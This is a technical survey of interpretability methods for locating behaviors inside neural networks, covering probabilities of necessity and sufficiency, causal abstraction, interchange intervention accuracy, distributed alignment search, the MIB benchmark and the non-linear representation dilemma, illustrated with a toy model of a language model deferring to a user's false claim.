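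Requiring both necessity and sufficiency suits a claim about a whole circuit better than a claim about one site. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects, such as choosing "is" over "are" after "The key". It counts a component as necessary if replacing its activation with an average brings the model's preference for the right verb close to zero. It does not test sufficiency, meaning whether a component could do the task alone, because it is difficult to define everything outside a circuit, especially when the "circuit" is a single component.

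Searching for the smallest circuit that passes the stricter test also creates a bias. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that such a circuit contains every input to an AND gate but needs only one input to each OR gate, so the search will discard redundant routes. The smallest circuit whose removal stops the behavior must instead contain every input to an OR gate but needs only one input to each AND gate. A published circuit can therefore be incomplete because of what the researchers chose to optimize, even if the search worked perfectly.

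Barez and colleagues' scores also have the weakness of average effects. They compare the behavior's average strength with and without the edit, so prompts on which the behavior got stronger can cancel out prompts on which it disappeared. A necessity score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that the site was necessary for a fifth of the prompts.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be defined without interventions. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) measure how sufficient a factor is for an outcome by $P(y \mid x)$, which is how often the outcome occurs when the factor is present. They measure how necessary the factor is by $P(x \mid y)$, which is how often the factor is present when the outcome occurs. They compare these to a classifier's precision and recall, respectively.

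On the 200 prompts, A is on exactly when the model shows the behavior, so both measures equal 1. They equal 1 whether the sites are redundant or jointly required, and they would equal 1 even if A had no effect on the output. Watson and colleagues don't present these measures as a replacement for Pearl's definitions. Their framework can also use information about interventions, and they hold that logical, probabilistic and causal readings are all useful. A claim about where a behavior arises needs the causal reading, so a paper that reports high "necessity" should explain how it measured necessity.

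### Whether ablation can show necessity

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability research often claims more than its evidence supports. It uses Pearl's three levels of causal question. The first is association, such as whether certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The second is intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third is counterfactual, such as whether a model that answered a particular harmful prompt would have refused it if the activations had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer questions at a higher one.

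In a case study on sufficiency and necessity, Joshi and colleagues describe a researcher who patches a set of components, sees the behavior change and calls the set "the mechanism". They argue that the experiment shows only that the intervention is sufficient to shift the model's outputs on average. Other components might do the same, and the behavior might have occurred without this set. They are right on both points, and even "sufficient" is, if anything, too strong, because an average shift could also come from an edit that removes the behavior.

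They go on to argue that necessity is a third-level question, which ablation alone can't answer because it also requires "a structural model specifying what is held fixed". Pearl's recipe for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Use what happened to infer the background conditions of the case.
2. Change the variable of interest.
3. Work out what would follow under the same background conditions.

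Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching carries out only the second step.

In a drug trial, nobody can give a patient the drug, watch the result, then go back and withhold it with everything else unchanged. Researchers can do almost that with a network, because its internal values follow deterministically from its input, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) both describe. For an ordinary run, the first step then only requires keeping the prompt, and the third is running the rest of the network. If the model samples its words at random, researchers can reuse the same random numbers or compare the probabilities instead.

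Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, explain that in a deterministic causal model, a statement about what would happen under an intervention is either true or false once the outside conditions are fixed. Its probability is the total probability of the conditions in which it is true. Models that specify only the probability of each effect given its causes give a range of possible answers instead. For a stated edit to a language model, researchers can therefore calculate PN by taking the prompts on which the site was on and the model showed the behavior, making the edit on each one, and counting how often the behavior disappears.

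Joshi and colleagues are right that an average effect doesn't establish necessity, but ablating a site on one particular prompt can answer a counterfactual question about that prompt. They may mean a more demanding question, such as whether the model would have refused if it had lacked the concept of harm. Rerunning the model can't answer that until someone specifies which activations would count as lacking the concept. They also leave room for the narrower claim about single prompts, since they list it as an open question when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers.

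The disagreement affects their statistics. In a pilot study, they coded 186 claims from 50 papers by the level of evidence the method provides and the level the wording implies. The wording was too strong for the method in 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored (53.5%), by one level in 76 claims and by two levels in 23. The coding rules treat ablation as second-level evidence and "necessary" as a third-level claim, so a paper that ablates a component on each prompt and correctly reports that it was necessary would count as overstating its results.

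The coding is uncertain in other ways too. A language model made the original classifications with human oversight, and seven models then repeated them. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. The rate of overstatement ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on which model did the coding. Treating some common phrases, such as "the circuit", as convention reduced the original figure to 47%.

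The paper's materials are also inconsistent about where some items belong. The coding rules place interchange interventions at the second level, while a checklist for researchers places them at the third. The rules classify "encodes" as a third-level word, but the checklist classifies it as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are reliable. The study is reasonable evidence that the field uses causal words loosely, but its figure of about half depends heavily on contested definitions.

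### Necessary compared with what

Researchers who can compute a counterfactual exactly must still choose which one to compute, including what value to substitute for a component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is arbitrary, because a component is not necessarily neutral when its output is zero. Besides averages and values from other inputs, the paper lists a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions and the value that results from adding random noise to the input. The paper uses zero for its own necessity tests, then repeats the main experiments with averages to check whether the results hold.

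A contrasting input gives the most control, but it also determines which components the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal components that track which leader the prompt names, but not components that represent that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

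To test whether a site is necessary for deference to a user's opinion, researchers could replace its activations with those from a prompt with no opinion, which would remove everything the opinion contributed there. They could instead use activations from a prompt in which the user endorses the correct answer, which would change only the opinion's content. A site could be necessary under the first replacement but not the second, so a reported probability of necessity (PN) of 0.9 is incomplete without a description of the replacement activations.

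PN and PS assume that setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. Researchers can test this by swapping the site's activations between two prompts on which the site is supposed to be off. If the model starts or stops showing the behavior, then "on" and "off" don't describe what the swap changes, and the resulting PN and PS don't measure the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

Researchers must also choose what to hold fixed. Normally, the components after the edited site recompute their values, and some may compensate for the loss, as *The Hydra Effect* found in real language models. Researchers can instead hold those components at their values from the ordinary run. Suppose a later head takes over only when A is missing. If that head recomputes its value, the behavior survives and A has a low PN, but if it is held fixed, the behavior disappears and A has a high PN.

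Both answers are correct, and they support different claims about location. Holding the later head fixed shows that the model's ordinary computation depends on A. Letting that head react shows whether removing A would stop the behavior in practice, which someone designing a safety edit needs to know.

High values for both probabilities don't show what a site represents. Suppose the user states an answer in each prompt, and the model either defers to it or stands firm. A site that encodes only whether the model defers could have a PN and a PS of 1. So could a site that encodes the user's answer when the model defers and nothing otherwise. Both tests exchange the presence of a signal for its absence, and the two sites carry their signals on the same prompts, so the tests can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires the swap described earlier, between two prompts on which the model defers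 to different answers.

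## The view that a location must match a causal model of the behavior

A swap between two prompts on which a model defers to different answers is a good test only if researchers first work out how swapping each kind of site would change the output. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, have turned this idea into a general standard. Researchers first write down a small causal model of how the network might produce the behavior. A site in the network counts as the location of a variable in the causal model if intervening on the site changes the network's output in the same way that intervening on the variable changes the causal model's output.

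*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into three stages: state the causal model, search for sites that might correspond to its variables, and test the correspondence with interchange interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger and colleagues, journal version 2025) gives the fullest statement of the theory.

### The causal model and the alignment

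A high-level causal model is a small structural causal model whose variables stand for concepts. For deference, it has the known answer $A$, the user's answer $U$ and the switch $D$ from the running example, plus the answer $Y$ that the model gives:

$$Y = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } D = 1 \\ A & \text{if } D = 0 \end{cases}$$

A list of which prompts have $D = 1$ is enough to test whether a site holds $D$. The causal model doesn't have to explain how the network sets $D$ from the wording of a prompt.

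An alignment connects the causal model to the network's variables, which are its activations. It divides them into non-overlapping groups, with one group $\Pi_X$ for each high-level variable $X$ and a remainder $\Pi_\bot$ that corresponds to nothing in the causal model. For each $X$, a map $\pi_X$ translates the activations in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. For example, $\Pi_D$ might be one attention head's output at the final token, with $\pi_D$ mapping some values of that output to 1 and others to 0.

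Researchers choose the groups and specify the maps for the inputs and outputs. The other maps follow from these. If the causal model has $D = 1$ on a prompt, then $\pi_D$ translates the site's value on that prompt as 1. Values that no prompt produces at the site have no translation. Geiger and colleagues point out that this procedure can fail, because a site may take the same value on two prompts for which the causal model gives different values of the variable. In that case the site can't hold the variable.

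Every alignment leaves out some of the network's variables, groups others together, and merges many activation values into one high-level value. The choice of which values to merge determines which concept the high-level variable represents. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if a model defers equally after "I believe" and "I think", a variable for the exact phrase is too narrow to explain its deference.

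Most of a language model's activations end up in the remainder, which the causal model leaves out. The language model still computes them as usual, and they may affect the output. Leaving them out is legitimate only if the causal model's predictions hold without taking them into account.

### The consistency condition

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level causal model. The map $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the causal model by applying each $\pi_X$ to its group, and $\omega$ translates interventions in the same way. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

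$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

Two procedures must give the same result. In the first, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and then translates the result into the causal model's variables. In the second, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the causal model.

Researchers can test every interchange intervention on a small enough network, but only a sample on a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Their causal model has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for the right pair. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. Swapping either variable alone gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source,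 and swapping both, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. The network's output matches the causal model's in every case.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many definitions in the literature are special cases of this condition. The usual condition compares whole computations, from input to output, under interventions. They also propose a stricter condition, which adds that each rule in the causal model must individually match a corresponding piece of the network. To meet it for deference, researchers would have to find the part of the network that combines $A$, $U$ and $D$, as well as the sites that hold them. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary abstractions meet this stricter condition.

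The standard also depends on which interventions on the network are translated into interventions on the causal model. Researchers usually choose interchange interventions, because the maps cover only values that a site takes on real inputs. Geiger and colleagues also allow steering interventions, but they warn that such an analysis may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how the network reasons. Ablation fits the theory too, but it can't show how a network uses a concept, because the causal model for ablation has variables only for the input, the output and whether someone has erased the concept.

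### Scoring a partial match

Large networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps in which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For a set $T$ of pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(b,s)\in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{site}\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

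The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The subscripts mean that the site or the variable $X$ takes the value it has on the source.

IIA depends heavily on which base and source inputs are paired. If the source is always the same as the base, no swap changes anything, and IIA is the causal model's accuracy at predicting the network's ordinary answers. IIA is also an average, so it doesn't show where the match fails. With an IIA of 80%, the causal model might be right about most types of input and wrong about one, or wrong occasionally on every type.

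In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used a different score that avoids this second problem. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One network, based on the language model BERT, reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. They sampled 1,000 examples that a network answered correctly, tried all one million ordered swaps, and looked for the largest subset in which every swap matched the causal model in both directions, which means the abstraction holds exactly on that subset. They required at least one swap in the subset to change the predicted answer, because a site with no effect would otherwise pass.

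BERT matched the causal model on much larger subsets than the LSTM did. For one variable, the relation between the objects of the two sentences, probes could decode the value at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions worked at only a few. The best of these was in the fourth layer, at the position of a single adjective. Interchange interventions therefore narrowed down where the network uses this information far more than probes did.

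### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 experiments aligned each variable with whole vectors, and other early work used groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why such alignments can miss a variable that is present. Their example is a network with two neurons that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. This always gives the right answer.

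The neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) for inputs 0 and 1, and (0.60, 1.28) for inputs 1 and 1. If the first neuron held the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first would make the network answer "true", since both inputs would then count as 1. But the neurons now sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

If the researcher undoes the rotation before swapping, the neuron values become the inputs again, (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating again gives (0.60, 1.28). These add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. Each input has its own direction, which combines both neurons.

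Here the right rotation was known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

1. Choose a site and decide how many coordinates, $k$, to assign to the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the activations $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ at the site.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$, which re-expresses them along new axes without losing information.
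4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
5. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the network's output with the output the causal model predicts for the same swap, and adjust $R$ to make the predicted output more likely. Repeat this for many pairs, without changing the network or the causal model.
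7. Fix $R$ and compute IIA on pairs that weren't part of the training.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$h(b) \leftarrow R^{\top}\left[(I - M)\,R\,h(b) + M\,R\,h(s)\right]$$

where $M$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. This is a swap within a subspace, with the projection $P = R^{\top} M R$. The training in step 6 uses gradient descent to minimize the cross-entropy, a measure of error that is small when the network gives a high probability to the predicted answer. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, so swapping one doesn't overwrite another.

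Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, much like the task with the shapes. They considered three causal models. One computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's ordinary behavior can't distinguish them. In the network's first layer, IIA was 88% to 100% for the model with both comparisons and 85% to 99% for the model with only the left one, depending on the size of the network and the subspace. For the model that stores the first object, it was 49% to 52%, about chance. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the model with both comparisons.

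A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a subspace in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether one word entails the other. The researchers then trained another rotation inside that subspace, which split it into a part for each word with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words, rather than a representation of the relation between them. Swapping both words has the same effect on the output as swapping the relation, because later layers can compute the relation from the words.

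In the network that compares pairs of objects, by contrast, the same attempt to extract the first object's identity from the subspace for the left comparison gave an IIA of only 50% to 51%. The network seems to have already computed the comparison by that point. A site that passes as a "defer" switch would need a similar check, since it might encode the tone of the user's request, with later layers computing whether to defer.

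The scores in both experiments come from the same pairs that trained the rotation. It takes 131,072 numbers to specify one 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional activations, so a rotation could fit the training pairs without capturing anything general. Testing on held-out pairs partly guards against this.

Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the comparison task. DAS couldn't raise IIA in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers regard this experiment as a check that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviors from random structure. The results for small networks seem to support that, but those for large ones suggest that a wide enough search can find a partial match that training didn't produce. Non-linear alignment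 maps would widen the search much further.

### A test for the "defer" switch

Suppose researchers have found a site that may hold $D$. In the base prompt, a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia but asks for a frank check. The model answers "Canberra", so $D = 0$. In the source prompt, a user says that Saturn is the largest planet and the model agrees, so $D = 1$. The researchers copy the site's value from the source run into the base run.

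If the site holds the switch and nothing else that matters, the model should now answer "Sydney", because the swap sets the switch to defer and this user claimed Sydney. If the model answers "Saturn", the site was carrying the other user's claim or the finished answer. If it still answers "Canberra", either the site has no effect or another route keeps the model from deferring.

One pair isn't enough to compute an IIA, so the invented test below uses four prompts.

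| Question | User's claim ($U$) | Known answer ($A$) | Defer ($D$) | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | 0 | Canberra |
| Planet nearest the Sun | Venus | Mercury | 0 | Mercury |
| Largest planet | Saturn | Jupiter | 1 | Saturn |
| Capital of Canada | Toronto | Ottawa | 1 | Toronto |

The researchers set $D$ according to what the model does on each prompt, so the causal model fits the ordinary answers automatically, and all the evidence has to come from the swaps. Using each prompt as the base with each of the others as the source gives 12 pairs. The answer should change in the 8 pairs where the switch has different values in the two prompts, and stay the same in the 4 where it has the same value. For example, copying the switch from the Saturn prompt into the Toronto prompt should leave the answer as "Toronto".

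The table shows how different sites would score if the network followed the rule perfectly.

| What the site carries | Correct when the answer should change | Correct when nothing should change | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the switch | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| The switch and the user's claim | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 0 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 33% |
| Only the user's claim | 0 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 17% |
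| The finished answer | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 0% |

If a site carries both the switch and the user's claim, it fails whenever the source has the switch on, because the intervention also copies the source's claim, which is the wrong one. A site with no effect on the output still scores 33%, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means little without a baseline. The same site would have scored 100% if the test had contained only pairs where the output should not change.

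The last row describes the residual stream after the final layer, which passes tests of necessity and sufficiency for almost any behavior. Here it scores zero because the swap copies over "Saturn" instead of turning on deference. This result depends on using different questions for the base and the source. If both prompts had asked about Australia and claimed Sydney, and differed only in the request for a frank check, the copied answer would have been "Sydney" or "Canberra", as predicted. The last layer and the site that carries both the switch and the claim would then both have scored 100%.

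The researchers can also test the rule that connects the variables. If they have a separate site for $U$, they could run the Australia prompt with the switch from the Saturn prompt and the user's claim from the Toronto prompt. The model should then answer that Toronto is the capital of Australia. Swapping only the switch should give "Sydney", and swapping only the claim should give "Canberra", because the switch is still off. The answer "Toronto" requires both sites to work as proposed and the later layers to combine their values by the rule.

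### What the test adds to necessity and sufficiency

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) measure whether the behavior disappears or appears. The causal model also predicts which answer the network will give, and it covers pairs where the swap should have no effect. A perfect score over pairs like those in the example implies that PN and PS are both 1 for the same swaps, because turning the switch off always stops deference and turning it on always produces it. The reverse doesn't hold. As noted earlier, a site that also carries the user's answer can have a PN and a PS of 1.

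Two networks with different PN and PS can still have the same overall IIA. In the earlier example of 200 prompts, PS was 0.9 and PN was 0.1 for redundant sites, and the reverse for sites that were both required. If the answers are otherwise as predicted, IIA over equal numbers of swaps in each direction is 50% in both networks. Researchers should therefore report IIA separately for swaps that turn the variable on, swaps that turn it off, and swaps that should change nothing.

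Some tests use only this last kind of prediction. One is causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues discuss. Researchers replace the activations that a hypothesis calls relevant with values from inputs that agree on the high-level variable, and replace everything else with values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as before. A site with no effect wouldn't pass as the whole explanation, because the random replacements would spoil the network's performance. But researchers never change the value of a high-level variable in this test, so it can't show that the network would produce "Sydney" when $D$ goes from 0 to 1.

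A low IIA may mean that the site is wrong, that the causal model is wrong, or that the variable is present in a form the search can't find. A high IIA is weaker evidence when the site is a subspace, because the edited activation combines parts from two real runs, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark. One of its two tracks measures how well methods locate the variables of a given causal model. A researcher submits an invertible function that re-expresses the activations at a site, along with a choice of coordinates for each variable. The benchmark then makes the swaps and computes IIA. It has separate examples for training, tuning and testing, including a private test set. It includes only examples where the model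 answers correctly on both inputs, so it measures how models succeed at these tasks rather than how they fail.

The multiple-choice task closely resembles the Sydney test. The proposed causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base question, labeled D, and second in the source question, labeled Q. Swapping the position variable should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping the answer variable should make it answer Q. If the site has no effect, the model will still answer D.

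The other tasks also include pairs designed to separate variables. In two-digit addition, the variable is the 1 that carries over from the units column to the tens. The answer to 17 + 25 should change from 42 to 32 if the carry is replaced with that of 30 + 47, which has no carry. In a task about cities, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to one about the language. Half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute, so a site with no effect would score about 50%.

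Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four simpler methods. One swaps the whole vector at a site. The other three learn which coordinates to swap. The coordinates are the activation's original numbers in one method, its principal components (the directions along which it varies most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

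| Method | Position of the answer, simple questions | Position of the answer, science questions | Carry in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected original numbers | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
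| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

The best layer's score matters more for localization, since a variable may exist in only a few layers. DAS has the highest score in every column, which is unsurprising because only DAS uses the causal model to construct its coordinates, while the other methods use it only to choose among existing ones. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the original numbers. For the position variable in the science questions, the best layer for DAS scored only slightly higher than the best layers for principal components and the original numbers, so locating that variable doesn't seem to require a specially trained rotation.

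The scores for the answer letter show that a finished answer is easy to locate. In both Llama and Gemma 2 2B, swapping the whole vector at the best layer gave an IIA of 100% for this variable on both sets of questions. For the position variable in Gemma, swapping the whole vector reached only 77% on the simple questions and 74% on the science questions, compared with 93% and 88% for DAS. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, however, it scored 99% for the position variable on the simple questions, almost as high as the 100% for DAS, so the vector at that layer and token seems to carry little else that affects the answer.

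Another task in the benchmark asks GPT-2 Small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The causal model's variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name. The benchmark scores this task by squared error instead of IIA, measuring how far GPT-2's preference between the two names is from the causal model's prediction. Swapping whole attention heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity, while DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. Assigning the two variables to different heads partly separates them, but subspaces within the heads separate them better.

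The carry was the hardest variable to find. In Gemma, every method performed at about chance, and DAS scored lower at its best layer (35%) than the methods that select principal components or autoencoder features (44%). Llama's best score of 65% is only weak evidence that it uses a carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models' scores may differ because only Llama treats a multi-digit number as a single token. They also suggest that these models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a non-linear form that none of the methods can find.

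## The objection that any network can be matched to any model

The definition of causal abstraction allows non-linear alignment maps, which could find a carry that a model represents in a non-linear form. The map only has to be invertible, so that researchers can convert an activation to new coordinates, swap some of them and convert the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without further limits on the map, almost any network matches any causal model that gives the same answers as the network when there is no intervention. Researchers could then get a perfect IIA at nearly any layer, as easily for a wrong causal model as for the right one, so the score would no longer show where a behavior is located.

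### The theorem

The theorem guarantees that invertible maps exist under which all interchange interventions give the outputs that the causal model predicts. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, since every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The paper proves that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
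3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but they seem able to produce nearly all their tokens in practice.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the causal model its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
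5. The network gives the right answer on every input, so it agrees with the causal model when nobody intervenes.

Only the last assumption is about behavior, and the deference example satisfies it automatically because researchers set $D$ according to what the model does. The theorem covers whole layers, with all token positions taken together. Sutter and colleagues conjecture that the second assumption also holds at a single position, which would bring the result closer to the narrow sites that most localization claims are about.

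### How the map produces the required answer

Suppose someone wants to show that a certain layer holds the "defer" switch. The layer can produce only countably many activations, while a number line has uncountably many points, so every activation can have its own number in each coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation. The first coordinate is labeled $D$, and the others form the remainder.

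In the swap from the Saturn prompt into the Australia prompt, the first coordinate comes from the Saturn run, so it gives $D = 1$. The others come from the Australia run, so they give Sydney as the user's claim and Canberra as the known answer. From these values, the causal model predicts "Sydney".

No ordinary run produces this mixture of coordinates, so the proof can define the map to convert it back into an activation that makes the rest of the network answer "Sydney". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are uncountably many of them, because tiny changes to an activation don't change the network's top answer. Only countably many mixtures need one, so each can have its own and the map stays invertible.

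The same construction works for a rival causal model that predicts "Saturn", by converting the mixture into a different activation, and it works in early and late layers. In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the causal model's answers, and the network only has to turn the activation the map selects into the corresponding answer. This gives perfect control over the output but no evidence about the network's own computation. The proof also requires the map to write activations that never occur on ordinary inputs, because reusing one that does would make the map impossible to invert.

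### What trained maps can do

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues reran the original experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS), using three kinds of map. The first left the neurons unchanged, and DAS searched for the best groups of them. The second was linear, and the third was a reversible residual network (RevNet), which becomes more flexible as it grows.

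The first task was again to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for the causal model that compares each pair and for the one that compares only the left pair. A researcher using only linear maps would probably have concluded that the network holds these comparisons in its first two layers. With the RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. So the apparent location depended on the restriction to linear maps as well as on the network.

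The causal model that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% accuracy, about chance, under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues explain this apparent counterexample to the theorem by the RevNet's limited size. The RevNet reached over 99% accuracy on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but never got above 55% when there were 1,280,000. They also found that no two of 1,280,000 inputs had the same activation, so the network hadn't completely lost the object's identity.

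It had made the identity hard to recover, though. In the third layer, the closest pair of activations that agreed on both comparisons was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair that disagreed. A RevNet of this size could still distinguish a plausible causal model from an implausible one, so the score isn't always trivial in practice. But a failure may be due to the size of the map, and we can't tell in advance what size is too large.

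The problem is clearer in untrained networks. In a small network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for the model with both comparisons in the best of five runs. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task has three pairs of objects. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, then whether the second and third pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the second pair matches, then whether at least one of the remaining pairs does, and answers "true" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold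 the second algorithm's variables there.

In that layer, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the algorithm that each network used. The rival algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With RevNets, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly in both networks. This is probably the strongest evidence against flexible maps, because we know which algorithm each network used.

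The language-model experiments used a name-completion task like the one in the MIB benchmark, but with a single high-level variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and trained each map on a million swaps in the middle layer. Only the two largest models ever learned the task, but with non-linear maps, IIA was 100% in randomly initialized models of every size.

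These models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't predict this result. The result is possible because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and the output of those runs depends on the map as well as the model. A map can therefore supply an ability that the model lacks. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every step, including the first.

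### Several explanations for the same evidence

Even without such flexible maps, an explanation may not be unique. Sutter and colleagues cite Maxime Méloux and others (2025), who showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different subspaces of it. The first result means that a good match at a site doesn't establish what the site represents. The second is a bigger problem for localization, because the same variable then has more than one candidate site and the scores give no reason to prefer any of them.

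Steering vectors have a similar problem, which follows from simple algebra. Let $f$ be the part of the network after the edited site, and suppose it ignores some direction $n$, so that adding any amount of $n$ leaves the output unchanged. Then for any steering vector $v$,

$$f(h + \alpha(v + n)) = f(h + \alpha v)$$

If adding $v$ to the activations makes the model defer, and the model ignores the direction $n$, then adding $v + n$ works equally well. When $n$ is at right angles to $v$ and three times as long, the cosine between $v$ and $v + n$ is only about 0.32, yet no test of the outputs can show which is the "deference direction". Real networks may not ignore any direction completely, but a direction that barely matters on the tested prompts causes nearly the same ambiguity. Good steering studies compare $v$ with random vectors, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since most random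 vectors have almost no component along $v$.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to go back to linear maps. They identified the right algorithm in the networks where it was already known. In the largest Pythia model, IIA under linear maps also rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while IIA under the eight-layer RevNet was high throughout. Another plausible reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information.

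Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that these results favor linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Some networks use non-linear codes. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position. A linear search could miss such a variable, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the site doesn't encode it. Linear maps can also be unreliable because even they may learn part of the task, as suggested by their IIA sometimes exceeding the language model's own accuracy.

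Researchers had the same argument about probes. A flexible probe can memorize a property that the network doesn't use, but restricting probes to simple ones risks missing properties that it does use. Researchers proposed remedies such as penalizing complex probes and reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but none won general acceptance. They could similarly report IIA for a series of increasingly flexible maps. In the small network, this would show that the third layer needs a more flexible map than the first, a useful finding about how they encode the comparisons.

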